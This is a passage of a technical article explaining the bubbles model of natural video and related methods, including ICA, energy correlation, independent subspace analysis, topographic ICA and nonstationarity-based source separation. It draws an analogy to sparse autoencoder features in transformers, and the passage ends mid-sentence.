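# Temporal correlation of component energies and the bubbles model of natural image sequences

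## Linear components of images and features of transformers

Hyvärinen, Hurri and Väyrynen published the bubbles model, a statistical model of natural video, in 2003. It describes the outputs of small linear filters, each tuned to something like an edge at a particular orientation and position. In video of ordinary scenes, several related filters become active at about the same time, stay active for a while and then return to near zero, although the sign of any one output is hard to predict. The model's basic unit is this burst of activity, called a "bubble". In *Publications by topic*, Hyvärinen describes the paper as a single framework for sparseness, temporal coherence and the pooling of filters.

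The bubbles model comes from the study of natural image statistics, in which researchers fit probability models to photographs of everyday surroundings. They do this partly for image processing and partly to explain biological vision, because they think evolution has adapted the visual system to regularities in the environment. *Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, 2009) describes in detail the linear models that the bubbles model builds on.

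A similar problem has since come up in research on transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. As with images, researchers write a long vector as a weighted sum of learned directions and try to work out what each direction represents. In both fields the result is a long, unordered list, and researchers need further evidence to tell which entries belong together.

### An image patch as a weighted sum

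A grey-scale patch of 32 × 32 pixels can be described by 1,024 brightness values, one per pixel, or as a weighted sum of building blocks. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate the second description with tiny images, two pixels high and three wide, that contain only vertical lines. The three building blocks B₁, B₂ and B₃ each have ones in a different column and zeros elsewhere. An image with the value 2 in its left and right columns and 0 in the middle is then 2B₁ + 2B₃, so three coefficients replace six pixel values. These three blocks cannot build an image with one isolated bright pixel. That requires a complete basis, which has six members for a six-pixel image.

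In general the model of a patch I is

I(x, y) = Σᵢ Aᵢ(x, y) sᵢ

where each Aᵢ is a basis vector, itself a small image, and sᵢ is its coefficient. The basis vectors are the same for every patch, while the coefficients change from patch to patch. To recover a coefficient, one multiplies the patch pixel by pixel with a set of weights and adds up the products:

sᵢ = Σ Wᵢ(x, y) I(x, y), summed over all pixels.

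The weights Wᵢ form a linear filter, and its signed output sᵢ is a component. If the basis vectors are orthogonal and of unit length, each filter equals its basis vector Aᵢ. Otherwise, inverting the matrix of basis vectors gives the filters. For the bases that matter here, Aᵢ is a smoothed version of Wᵢ, with essentially the same location, orientation and spatial frequency.

Any patch has infinitely many such descriptions, one for every complete basis, so the reason for preferring one has to come from the statistics of images.

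### Whitening

The most obvious regularity is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Whitening removes it with a linear transformation that makes the variables uncorrelated and gives them unit variance. This usually involves principal component analysis, which finds the orthogonal directions along which the data vary most. The data's projection on each direction is then divided by its standard deviation. Hyvärinen and colleagues first subtract the mean brightness of each patch, and they keep only the quarter of the principal components with the largest variance. This reduces a patch of 1,024 pixels to 256 numbers and discards the very finest patterns, which a pixel grid represents badly anyway.

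Whitening does not determine the basis, because any rotation of white data is also white. A linear transform of n variables has n² coefficients, but the covariance matrix is symmetric, so it provides only n(n + 1)/2 equations. For 256 variables, that means 65,536 unknowns and 32,896 equations. If the data were Gaussian, there would be no basis for preferring one rotation over another, since a white Gaussian distribution is the same after every rotation. Image data are far from Gaussian, which makes some rotations better than others.

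### Sparseness and kurtosis

The linear components of images are nearly always sparse. A sparse variable is near zero most of the time and occasionally very large, more so than a Gaussian variable of the same variance. Its probability density has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. A small variance does not make a variable sparse, because sparseness is compared only after scaling variables to equal variance.

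The classical measure is kurtosis, which for a variable s with zero mean is

kurt(s) = E{s⁴} − 3(E{s²})²

where E stands for the average. It is zero for a Gaussian variable, positive for a sparse one, and −6/5 for a uniform distribution of unit variance. Suppose that s equals 0 with probability 0.8 and ±√5 with probability 0.1 each. Its variance is 1 and its kurtosis 2. Now move some of the probability to middling values, so that s takes each of the values ±1 and ±2 with probability 0.1 and is otherwise zero. The variance is still 1, but the kurtosis falls to 0.4.

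Kurtosis is very sensitive to rare extreme values because it uses the fourth power. In a sample of 1,000 values with unit variance, a single value of 10 raises the kurtosis to at least 7. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore prefer less sensitive measures, such as the average of −|s| or of −log cosh s, a smooth function with a similar shape. At fixed variance, these measures are also large when most values are near zero and the rest are far from it.

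### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) turns the preference for sparse outputs into a statistical model. It assumes that the coefficients sᵢ are statistically independent, that their distributions are not Gaussian, and (mostly for convenience) that the basis is invertible. Independence is much stronger than lack of correlation. It requires the joint density to be the product of the separate densities, p(s₁, s₂) = p₁(s₁) p₂(s₂), so knowing s₁ gives no information about s₂.

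One fits the model by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the filters under which the observed patches are most probable. Write zₜ for the whitened version of patch number t, out of T patches, vᵢ for the filters that act on it, and V for the matrix of these filters. The quantity to maximise is

log L = T log |det V| + Σᵢ Σₜ log pᵢ(vᵢᵀzₜ).

If V may only be a rotation, its determinant is ±1, so the first term is zero and only the sum of the log densities of the outputs remains. A common choice of sparse density is the Laplacian, for which log p(s) is −√2|s| plus a constant. The filters with the highest likelihood are then those whose outputs have the smallest average absolute value at unit variance, meaning the sparsest outputs. For image data, finding independent components is nearly the same computation as finding sparse ones.

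The central limit theorem gives some intuition for why this should work. A sum of several independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables are, so a filter that mixes two true components tends to have a less sparse output than a filter that isolates one of them. This argument is not a proof, because the theorem holds exactly only in the limit of infinitely many terms.

ICA does not determine the sign of each component. Reversing the signs of both sᵢ and its basis vector Aᵢ turns a light bar on a dark background into a dark bar on a light one in the basis vector, but leaves the image patch unchanged. The sign of a component is therefore meaningful only relative to the arbitrary sign chosen for its basis vector. The component's energy, sᵢ², does not depend on that choice.

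Hyvärinen and colleagues applied the method to 50,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels from natural images. Nearly all of the basis vectors look like short pieces of edge or bar, each with a definite orientation and confined to a small part of the patch. They vary in size, and most are small. The model did not include edges or orientations in advance. In *Independent Component Analysis and its Extensions as Models of Natural Image Statistics*, Hoyer and Hyvärinen compare such bases to the wavelets used in signal processing, except that here the data determine the shapes.

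### Simple cells, complex cells and phase

The shapes interested neuroscientists because they resemble the receptive fields of simple cells, which are neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process input from the eyes. A simple cell's receptive field has elongated, side-by-side regions where light either raises or lowers the cell's firing rate. The cell's response is approximately a weighted sum of the light intensities, like the output of a linear filter. A Gabor function, which is a sinusoidal wave multiplied by a bell-shaped window, describes the weights well, and the filters that ICA yields have much the same form.

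A Gabor filter has a phase as well as a position, an orientation and a frequency. The phase determines where the light and dark stripes fall within the window. With a light stripe in the middle and a dark one on either side, the filter matches a bar. Shifting the wave by a quarter of a cycle makes the filter light on one side of the centre and dark on the other, so it matches an edge. A bar that strongly excites the first filter produces almost no output in the second, even though they differ only in phase. Simple cells are selective for phase in this way.

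Complex cells, which are neurons in the same area, are not. They are as particular as simple cells about orientation and place, but an edge and a bar at the same place and orientation excite them about equally, and so do a white bar and a black one. This is what invariance to phase means. The standard account, the energy model, takes the outputs of two Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart, squares them and adds the squares. Some trigonometry shows why it works. A wave of amplitude A and phase ψ is

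A cos(ωx + ψ) = C cos(ωx) + S sin(ωx), with C = A cos ψ and S = −A sin ψ.

The two filters approximately recover C and S, and C² + S² = A² for any phase ψ. The phase determines the signs of the two components and how the energy divides between them.

Both accounts simplify the biology. Real neurons saturate and inhibit one another, and Hyvärinen and colleagues warn against reading the energy model as proof that complex cells add up the outputs of simple ones. A neuron also cannot fire at a negative rate, so modelers usually represent one linear filter with two cells that have opposite receptive fields, one for the positive part of the filter's output and one for the negative part.

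In the energy model, the modeller decides which two filters form a pair. ICA doesn't help with that decision, because it assumes that all components are independent of each other. Nothing in the fitted model of 256 filters indicates that an edge filter and a bar filter at the same spot are related.

### The dependence that ICA leaves behind

That assumption is false for natural images. ICA finds the most independent components that a linear transformation can give, but these are still dependent. A linear transformation has only n² adjustable numbers, whereas independence requires the covariance of f(sᵢ) and g(sⱼ) to be zero for every pair of functions f and g, which is infinitely many conditions. Only data that arose from independent components could satisfy them all. When Hyvärinen and colleagues generated artificial patches from the fitted model, drawing each component independently, the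 patches had more edge-like structure than those from a Gaussian model but were still very different from real image patches.

Two components can be uncorrelated, so that the sign of one does not predict the sign of the other, and still tend to be active in the same patches. This remaining dependence is called energy correlation. The bubbles model and its predecessors use it as information about which filters belong together.

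### Activation vectors and sparse autoencoders

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes an activation vector for each token position, typically with several thousand entries. Individual entries are often hard to interpret. A widespread working hypothesis is that the network represents features of the text (for example, that it is in French or part of a quotation) as directions in the space of activation vectors, and that an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present.

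The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that researchers train to reproduce activation vectors by way of a sparse code. From an activation vector x it computes numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, mostly by taking a weighted sum of the entries of x, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. It then rebuilds the vector as

x ≈ c + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

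where c is a constant vector and each dⱼ is a learned direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and either penalises activity in the code or caps the number of fⱼ that may differ from zero at once. Each unit of the code is a latent.

In the analogy with the image model, the activation vector corresponds to the patch, the directions dⱼ to the basis vectors, and successive token positions to successive video frames. Unlike the image model, a sparse autoencoder generally has many more latents than the activation vector has entries, so no exact inverse exists and the code is only an estimate. Its latents are also usually non-negative, so a property with two opposite poles along one axis takes two latents, much as one linear filter takes two neurons. Because a non-negative latent's magnitude equals its value, the distinction between correlated magnitudes and correlated signs arises only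 for signed quantities, such as the projection of an activation vector on a direction.

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and a position on a circle takes two coordinates, neither of which means much alone. A sparse autoencoder may cover the circle with several latents, each active for one part of it, but its output doesn't show that these latents belong together, just as with the edge filter and the bar filter. Later sections treat such irreducible features more precisely.

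We need a statistic that shows which directions form a group. Ordinary correlation can miss the circle, because the two coordinates are uncorrelated if the points are spread evenly around it. But both coordinates are near zero wherever the text has nothing to do with days of the week.

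## Energy correlation and the pooling of components

Energy correlation can link the two coordinates of a circle, just as it links an edge filter and a bar filter at the same spot. Two components s₁ and s₂ have it if the covariance of their squares is positive:

cov(s₁², s₂²) = E{s₁² s₂²} − E{s₁²} E{s₂²} > 0.

Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, call energy correlation arguably the simplest and most intuitive dependence beyond linear correlation, because it amounts to simultaneous activation. They also chose it because Simoncelli and Schwartz had found in 1999 that strong correlation of energies is the main dependence between the outputs of wavelet-like filters applied to images. The same holds for the components that ICA extracts from natural images. Their correlations are strong after any transformation that ignores sign, such as squaring,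 taking the absolute value or recording only whether |s| exceeds 1. Energy correlation is defined at a single moment, though energies can also be correlated across time.

### A shared variance

A simple way to produce energy correlation is to multiply two independent variables by the same random factor:

s₁ = v z₁, s₂ = v z₂.

Here z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and v is a non-negative variance signal that is independent of both and takes a new value for each patch. (These are single random numbers, unlike the filters vᵢ and patches zₜ in the ICA likelihood.) The ordinary covariance is zero, because

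E{s₁s₂} = E{v²} E{z₁} E{z₂} = 0.

For the energies, the averages of z₁² and z₂² are both 1, so

cov(s₁², s₂²) = E{v⁴} − (E{v²})² = Var(v²).

This is positive unless v is constant. The variance signal also makes each component sparse. A Gaussian variable of unit variance has E{z⁴} = 3, and therefore

kurt(s₁) = 3E{v⁴} − 3(E{v²})² = 3 Var(v²).

In this model, then, the sparseness of each component and the dependence between them come from the same fluctuation in v.

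Suppose that v² is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Both components are then zero in 90% of patches and active in the rest. The average of v² is 1, so each component has unit variance. The average of v⁴ is 10, so the energy covariance is 10 − 1 = 9 and the kurtosis is 27. Dividing the covariance by the variance of an energy, which is 3 × 10 − 1 = 29, gives an energy correlation of 9/29, or about 0.31.

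The coefficient is low even though the two components always switch on together, because z₁² and z₂² vary independently in the active patches and squaring exaggerates their extremes. For components of unit variance, the coefficient equals Var(v²)/(3 Var(v²) + 2), so it stays below 1/3 however much v varies. The correlation between the magnitudes |s₁| and |s₂| in the same example is about 0.61. Two components with an energy correlation of only 0.3 can therefore share their variance completely.

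In photographs, some shared variance has little to do with which filters belong together. The light reaching the eye is the reflectance of a surface multiplied by the illumination, so brighter light raises the contrast of everything in a patch. A patch of clear sky has almost no contrast, so every filter's output is close to zero. Both effects act like one variance signal for the whole patch, which links every filter to every other. Dividing each patch by its overall contrast, a step called contrast gain control, reduces both the energy correlations and the kurtosis of the components, but substantial energy correlations remain. To find groups, a model needs several variance signals, each shared by only some of the components.

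### Why only the subspace can be recovered

For a given value of v, the joint density of the pair is

p(s₁, s₂ | v) = (1/(2πv²)) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/(2v²)).

Given v, the joint density of s₁ and s₂ depends on them only through s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, and averaging over v does not change that. The distribution is therefore rotationally symmetric, so rotating the two axes by any angle gives a new pair of components with exactly the same distribution. However much data is available, it can determine only the plane that the two basis vectors span, or the subspace for a larger group, and not which axes within it are the original ones.

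This depends on z₁ and z₂ being Gaussian, since only Gaussian variables can be both independent and rotationally symmetric. If the z's had another distribution, the distribution of the data would depend on the original axes, although the energy covariance would still be Var(v²).

In *A Two-Layer Model of Natural Stimuli Estimated with Score Matching*, Köster and Hyvärinen (2009) tested their method on artificial data. They generated 5,000 observations of 21 Gaussian variables in seven groups of three, multiplied each group by its own random variance signal and mixed the results linearly. The method recovered the seven groups. They note that the components in such a model are identifiable only up to the subspace they belong to.

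In polar coordinates, s₁ and s₂ become a distance r = √(s₁² + s₂²) and an angle θ. The symmetry means that r and θ are independent and that θ is uniformly distributed. In the energy model of complex cells, r corresponds to the amplitude of a wave and θ to its phase. The model therefore implies that a pattern's strength carries no information about whether it is an edge or a bar.

A convenient density with this symmetry is

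p(s₁, s₂) = (3/(2π)) exp(−√3 √(s₁² + s₂²)).

It is a two-dimensional relative of the Laplacian density from ICA. Each component has unit variance and a kurtosis of 2, and the energy covariance is 2/3, which gives an energy correlation of 1/6. (Some printed versions have 2/(3π) as the constant, but the density would then integrate to 4/9 instead of 1.) The variance of s₂ is 2/3 when s₁ is 0 and about 1.7 when s₁ is 2 or −2. The mean of s₂ is zero for every value of s₁, so a large s₁ makes a large s₂ more likely without favouring either sign.

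### Independent subspace analysis

*Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer, 1999) presented two extensions of ICA that allow dependent components. The first is independent subspace analysis, which *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer, 2000) describes in full. The modeller divides the components into groups of equal size. Components in the same group may depend on each other, but the groups must be independent. Each group has a rotationally symmetric density, so its likelihood depends only on its pooled energy, the sum of its squared components.

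Write eₖₜ for the pooled energy of group k in patch number t, out of T patches. With V again standing for the matrix of filters on whitened patches, the quantity to maximise is

log L = T log |det V| + Σₜ Σₖ G(eₖₜ)

where G is the logarithm of the density inside a group, written as a function of the pooled energy. If V may only be a rotation, the first term is zero, as in ICA. For the density given above, G(y) = −√3 √y plus a constant. Groups of one component bring back ordinary ICA with sparse outputs.

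Maximising this likelihood makes the pooled energies as sparse as possible, which favours groups whose components have correlated energies. Suppose two components are each zero 90 per cent of the time. Their pooled energy is also zero 90 per cent of the time if they share a variance signal, as in the earlier example, but only 81 per cent of the time if their variance signals are independent. Pooling unrelated filters reduces sparseness for the same reason that mixing independent components does in ICA.

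The shape of G matters here. If G were a straight line, the density would be Gaussian and the components in a group would be independent. Sharing a variance signal always gives a convex G, one whose downward slope becomes gentler as the energy grows. The reverse holds approximately. For s₂ near zero,

G(s₁² + s₂²) ≈ G(s₁²) + G′(s₁²) s₂².

For a fixed s₁, this expression is the logarithm of a Gaussian density in s₂ with variance 1/(2|G′(s₁²)|). As s₁² grows, a convex G becomes flatter and the variance of s₂ rises, so the energies are positively correlated.

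The natural images determine what the members of a group have in common, since the objective does not specify orientation or phase. With 64 groups of four components, the model produces Gabor-like filters from 50,000 contrast-normalised patches of 32 × 32 pixels, again reduced to 256 dimensions. The filters in a group have similar positions and frequencies and strongly correlated orientations, but their phases show no relation. The pooled energy of a group is therefore selective for orientation and frequency but much less sensitive to phase, like the response of a complex cell. Some groups are almost completely insensitive to phase, while others retain some preference.

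The pooled responses are notable for combining insensitivity to phase with a preference for one orientation and one frequency. Insensitivity to phase alone is unimpressive, because the summed squares of several filters with random weights also change little as the phase of a wave changes. The ups and downs of their individual responses tend to cancel, but random filters do not also prefer one orientation and one frequency. It is also informative that the filters in a group differ in phase, since the objective would allow a group that differed only in orientation and was therefore invariant to orientation. For natural images, groups that differ in phase have the higher likelihood.

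Energy correlations are much stronger within these groups than between them, but the model requires them to be zero between groups, and they are not. For patches of 24 × 24 pixels, the likelihood is higher with groups than with single components, as in ICA, and peaks at 32 components per group. That number depends heavily on how contrast is normalised, so it is weak evidence about the natural size of a group. The gain over ICA has better support, since Hyvärinen's list of publications describes his 2007 paper with Köster as showing that independent subspace analysis is a better statistical model of natural images.

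The improvement is hard to see in images generated from the model. Combining the pooled energies from real patches with randomly chosen angles within each group produces patches that look much like those from ICA. Both models still fail to capture some of the structure of natural images.

### Topographic independent component analysis

Separate groups impose sharp boundaries. Two filters either belong to the same group or count as independent, even if the orientations of natural edges vary continuously from one to the other. Topographic ICA, the second extension, arranges the components on a grid and lets the dependence fall off with distance. Hyvärinen and colleagues define the neighbourhoods on the grid with a function h(i, j), which in its simplest form is 1 if components i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Each component has its own variance signal

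vᵢ = φ(Σₖ h(i, k) uₖ), with sᵢ = vᵢ zᵢ.

The variables uₖ are non-negative and independent, one for each position on the grid, and φ is a fixed monotonic function. Nearby components depend on many of the same uₖ, so their variance signals are similar. If every neighbourhood is a 3 × 3 square of components, two side-by-side components share six of their nine uₖ. Components two steps apart in the same row share three, and at three steps they share none and are independent.

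The components remain linearly uncorrelated. The energy covariance of two components equals the covariance of vᵢ² and vⱼ². The covariance of the underlying sums is positive whenever the two neighbourhoods overlap. Because φ is monotonic, the paper conjectures that the covariance stays positive after φ transforms the sums.

The exact likelihood contains an integral over all the uₖ that nobody can solve in closed form. By choosing Gaussian z's and a convenient φ, and replacing one sum by its largest structural term, the component's own u, Hyvärinen and colleagues obtained a lower bound that is easy to compute:

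log L ≈ T log |det V| + Σₜ Σⱼ G(Σᵢ h(i, j) sᵢₜ²)

where sᵢₜ is component i in patch t. The inner sum is the pooled energy of the neighbourhood around position j. The formula differs from that of independent subspace analysis only in which energies it pools. If h(i, j) is 1 within separate groups and 0 between them, it reduces to the earlier objective, apart from repeating each group's term once per member. With 3 × 3 neighbourhoods on a grid without borders, each component instead contributes to nine different pools.

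To check the approximation, they generated data from the model with 20 components on a ring and fitted the model to the mixtures. The method recovered the components and their order on the ring from several starting points and with three choices of G. When the neighbourhoods used for fitting were smaller than the true ones, it produced only locally ordered patches. Somewhat larger neighbourhoods unexpectedly improved convergence.

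Hyvärinen and colleagues argue for including the grid in the fitting because natural images do not have one well-defined set of independent components. It would be simpler to run ICA first and then group the components by the energy correlation of each pair of outputs. But there may be more suitable filters than a basis can hold, perhaps infinitely many, and ICA selects different ones from each random starting point. A selection made without regard to dependence may leave out filters whose energies correlate with those of the filters it includes. Using the dependence during fitting favours a set that can be arranged in a meaningful order.

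### Maps from natural images

For the main experiment, they took 50,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels from photographs of animals, meadows and forests, and kept 160 principal components. They arranged the components on a torus, a rectangular grid whose opposite edges join, so that no component lay at a border. The basis vectors resembled those of ordinary ICA, but neighbours on the grid had similar positions, orientations and frequencies. With 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, spatial frequency was important in organising the map. With 5 × 5 neighbourhoods, orientation and position dominated, frequency had little influence and the basis vectors were more elongated. A smaller neighbourhood, of a component and its four immediate neighbours, gave only weak order and results closer to those of ordinary ICA.

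Adjacent basis vectors on the map had very different phases, so the pooled energy of a neighbourhood behaved like a complex cell. To test this, the researchers fitted a larger model to patches of 32 × 32 pixels, with 625 components on a 25 × 25 torus and 5 × 5 neighbourhoods. They found the Gabor pattern that most excited each neighbourhood, then varied its phase, position and orientation in turn. As the phase changed, a neighbourhood's response usually stayed above half its maximum, unlike that of a single filter. The neighbourhoods also tolerated larger shifts of position than the filters did, but were about as selective for orientation. The smaller 16 × 16 models had given less satisfactory tuning results, probably because they had too few components for position to change smoothly across the grid.

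In *Errata for book Natural Image Statistics*, Hyvärinen (2014) withdraws the textbook's plot of phases on a topographic map because the program computed the phase of a wave relative to the whole patch instead of within each filter's own window. He adds that the conclusion should still be correct, since a 2001 study computed the phases properly.

The correlation between two components' energies fell as the distance between them on the grid grew, but it levelled off at a positive value, whereas the model requires it to reach zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues expect that it would reach zero with much larger patches. Arranging the components topographically reduced their independence only slightly. A summary measure of how far the components depart from Gaussian distributions differed by about 2 per cent between topographic and ordinary ICA, compared with about 50 per cent between ICA and principal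 component analysis.

Neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex often have related preferences. This arrangement may save wiring. If complex cells pool the outputs of simple cells, placing those simple cells side by side shortens the connections. Hyvärinen and colleagues call such arguments quite speculative.

They also tried the method on recordings of the brain's magnetic field from a volunteer who blinked, moved their eyes and bit their teeth together to create disturbances. In a model with 20 components on a ring, the signals from biting were next to each other, as were two signals from the eyes. The signals from the heartbeat and a digital watch a metre from the sensors were also neighbours, but only by coincidence. They were not consistently adjacent in runs from other starting points, whereas the biting cluster appeared practically every time. Every component on a ring has neighbours,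 so proximity on one map is weak evidence of a relationship unless it recurs across runs or the energies are clearly correlated.

### Pooling weights fixed in advance

Both models learn their filters from the data, but the modeller chooses how to pool them. Independent subspace analysis requires groups of one size, weights all members equally and never assigns a filter to two groups. If natural images contained some pools of two filters and others of six, a model with groups of four would have to merge the small pools and split the large ones. Topographic ICA lets pools overlap, but the modeller still chooses the width of the neighbourhoods and the dimension of the grid. Hyvärinen and colleagues chose two dimensions only because a flat map is convenient to look at. Their 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 maps differ, which shows that such choices affect the result.

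This also limits the complex-cell results, which show that pools filled from natural images contain filters with different phases, but not that the images require pooling of that form.

Köster and Hyvärinen tested this by learning the pooling weights together with the filters. Their model has the log density

log p = −Σₖ √(1 + Σᵢ mₖᵢ sᵢ²) − log Z

where mₖᵢ ≥ 0 is the weight of component i in pool k. The constant Z, which makes the density integrate to 1, depends on the weights and has no simple formula. This is a large part of why earlier models fixed them. Score matching avoids the problem by fitting the gradient of the log density with respect to the data, in which Z does not appear.

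They used 20,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, reduced to 120 dimensions, and allowed 120 pools, which gave 14,400 weights to learn. More than 10,000 of these ended at or near zero. Most pools combined a few filters with similar orientation, frequency and position but different phases, as the earlier models had assumed or encouraged. Learning both layers at once also changed the filters. When the researchers held the filters fixed and learned only the weights, the responses of even the most phase-invariant tenth of pools still varied by 40 per cent with phase, but this variation almost disappeared when they learned both together. The same method, applied to short windows of recorded speech, pooled sounds of similar frequency at slightly different times, in some cases only three to a pool.

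These results support pooling by energy, but they depend on several modeling choices. Köster and Hyvärinen started the fitting with one filter per pool and fixed the sum of the weights in each pool. When they fixed the sum of the squared weights instead, a second group of pools appeared that combined more filters and were less selective for position. When they allowed negative weights and changed the functions in the model, some versions produced features that resembled products of two Gabor filters, and others produced a strong response surrounded by weak inhibition. They kept the non-negative version partly because it resembled the visual cortex. In Karklin and Lewicki's earlier model, which also learned its second layer, about half of the higher-order components were broad patterns that involved a large share of the filters.

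Still photographs thus give clear evidence that components have correlated energies, but weaker evidence about the exact boundaries of the pools. Every objective described here is a sum over patches, so shuffling the patches would not change its value. Video also has a temporal order, which Hurri and Hyvärinen used in a two-layer model to learn complex-cell-like pooling from natural image sequences.

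## Temporal correlation of energies

In video, a component has a value s(t) at every time t, so its energy can be correlated with its own past as well as with the energies of other components. For a time lag τ, the covariance is

cov(s(t)², s(t−τ)²) = E{s(t)² s(t−τ)²} − E{s(t)²} E{s(t−τ)²}.

A component has temporal coherence of energy if its energies are positively correlated over time, meaning that a large output of either sign makes another large output of either sign more likely a time τ later. Linear autocovariance, E{s(t) s(t−τ)}, also compares a component with its past but keeps the signs, so it is zero when the signs vary at random. Sparseness depends only on how often each value occurs, regardless of order.

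The earlier example of a variance signal, in which v² was 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, shows the difference. Suppose v² keeps its value for a block of ten time steps before taking a new one, while the Gaussian variable z changes at every step. Two successive steps fall in the same block nine times out of ten, so the average of v(t)² v(t−1)² is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. Subtracting 1, the product of the two average energies, gives an energy covariance of 8.1 at a lag of one step. The covariance falls by 0.9 with each further step and reaches zero at a lag of ten. The linear autocovariance is zero at every lag because z is independent across time steps. Shuffling the time steps removes the energy covariance but leaves the kurtosis at 27.

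A component can also be temporally coherent without being sparse. If z is always +1 or −1 and v² switches at random between 0.5 and 1.5, again in blocks of ten, the kurtosis is −1.75, well below that of a Gaussian variable. The energy covariance at a lag of one step is still positive, at 0.225.

Linear autocorrelation can produce energy covariance too. A Gaussian signal with unit variance and a linear autocorrelation of r has an energy covariance of 2r², which is 1.62 for r = 0.9, even though its variance is constant. To find out whether a component's level of activity persists, one has to remove the linear autocorrelation first or subtract its contribution.

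### Why linear autocorrelation is not enough

It might seem simpler to look for filters with the highest linear autocorrelation. For an output of unit variance,

E{(s(t) − s(t−τ))²} = 2 − 2E{s(t) s(t−τ)},

so these are the filters whose outputs change least between frames. For linear filters, this is the same as slow feature analysis, the minimisation of change in an output.

In natural video, this criterion favours filters with low spatial frequencies. Suppose a striped pattern moves by one pixel between two frames. If its period is 16 pixels, it moves through a sixteenth of a cycle, and a matching filter's outputs in the two frames have a correlation of cos 22.5°, or about 0.92. If its period is 4 pixels, the same movement is a quarter of a cycle and the correlation is zero. The finer filter therefore scores zero even if its pattern stays in view.

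The energy criterion also favours the coarse filter in this example, but it does detect that the fine pattern persists. Suppose the stripes are absent 90 per cent of the time, have a fixed amplitude and a random phase when present, and are present in both frames or in neither. With outputs of unit variance, the energy covariance is then 4 for the fine filter and about 12.5 for the coarse one.

Hyvärinen demonstrates another limitation of linear autocorrelation in *Activity bubbles and natural image sequences*. If two uncorrelated signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same variance and the same autocovariance, c, their mixture y = a s₁ + b s₂ with a² + b² = 1 has the autocovariance a²c + b²c = c and the same variance as the originals. Maximising autocorrelation therefore cannot distinguish the original signals from such mixtures.

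For energies, the coefficients enter to the fourth power. If the two signals are independent and have no linear autocorrelation, the energy covariance of the mixture is

cov(y(t)², y(t−τ)²) = a⁴c₁ + b⁴c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are now the energy covariances of the two signals. Take two independent components like the one in the block example, with c₁ = c₂ = 8.1, and mix them with a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. The energy covariance of the mixture is only about 4.4. An equal mixture has 4.05, exactly half the value of either original. Maximising energy covariance therefore separates the signals, even though their linear autocovariances are identical.

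### Separating sources by their changing variance

Blind source separation recovers signals from their mixtures without knowing how they were mixed. Most methods rely on either the non-Gaussian distributions of the sources, as ICA does, or their linear autocorrelations. *A Neural Net for Blind Separation of Nonstationary Signals* (Matsuoka et al., 1995) introduced a third approach, which uses sources whose variances change over time. Its neural network recovers the sources from an equal number of linear mixtures. *Equivariant nonstationary source separation* (2002) explains that the network needs only second-order decorrelation, meaning that it makes its outputs linearly uncorrelated while their variances change.

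Earlier, whitening left the rotation undetermined, but that was with a single covariance matrix for all the data. Suppose that two sources have variances of 1.5 and 0.5 in the first half of a recording and 0.5 and 1.5 in the second. Over the whole recording, both have unit variance. Their equal mixtures,

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2,

are also white over the whole recording. But their covariance is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5 in the first half and −0.5 in the second. Only the original sources, apart from their order and signs, are uncorrelated in both halves. This works even if the sources are Gaussian within each half, a case in which ordinary ICA on the separate halves would fail.

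Counting equations gives the same answer for larger problems. For 256 variables, one covariance matrix provides about half the equations needed, but two time windows provide 65,792. Setting each source's variance to 1 in the first window fixes its scale and leaves 65,792 unknowns, made up of 65,536 coefficients and the 256 variances in the second window. The solution is unique, apart from the order and signs of the sources, if no two sources have the same variance in the second window. With more windows, it is enough that no two sources have variances that are proportional across all windows.

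Hyvärinen (2001), in *Blind source separation by nonstationarity of variance*, took a related approach based on cumulants, which are combinations of averages that add up in a simple way when one adds independent variables. For a signal of zero mean and its delayed copy, the relevant cumulant is

cov(s(t)², s(t−τ)²) − 2(E{s(t) s(t−τ)})².

The second term subtracts the 2r² that a Gaussian signal would produce. As a result, the cumulant of a mixture of two independent sources is a⁴ times that of the first plus b⁴ times that of the second, even if the sources have linear autocorrelations. Optimising such a criterion can separate independent sources whose variances change smoothly enough to be similar at nearby time points.

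These methods have difficulty with the components that a model of natural images should group together. If two components with Gaussian z's share a variance signal, their variances are in proportion in every window, so all their rotated versions remain uncorrelated. The energy criterion can't distinguish the rotations either, because each component's energy is now correlated with the other's past energy. This adds 2a²b²c to the covariance of the mixture, making the total (a² + b²)²c = c for every rotation. So even when the order of the frames is known, only the subspace of such a group can be recovered, as with still images.

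A shared variance signal is less of an obstacle if the z's are not Gaussian. *Estimating Functions for Blind Separation When Sources Have Variance Dependencies* shows that many ICA algorithms also work for such sources under mild conditions, although in principle they should not. According to its analysis, separation can rely on normalised sources, whose variances are constant, so the dependence between the original sources' activity levels does no harm. Hyvärinen and Hurri had already proposed an algorithm for such sources in 2004 that requires no assumptions about their distributions and no parametric model of their dependence.

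### Time-contrastive learning

All of this assumes linear mixing. If the observed vector x is an unknown nonlinear function of independent sources, the problem generally has no unique solution unless the data have further structure, such as an order in time. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) showed in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* that changing variances can provide that structure.

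Their method divides a time series into segments and trains a neural network to identify the segment that each x came from. The network takes one time point at a time as input, so it can't use the order of points within a segment. But if the variances of the sources differ between segments, the magnitudes of the sources at that point help identify the segment. An unusually large magnitude, for instance, makes it more likely that the point came from a segment where that source has a high variance. To classify the points well, the network has to compute something like these magnitudes.

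The theory assumes that the function from sources to observations is smooth and invertible, and that source i has the log density

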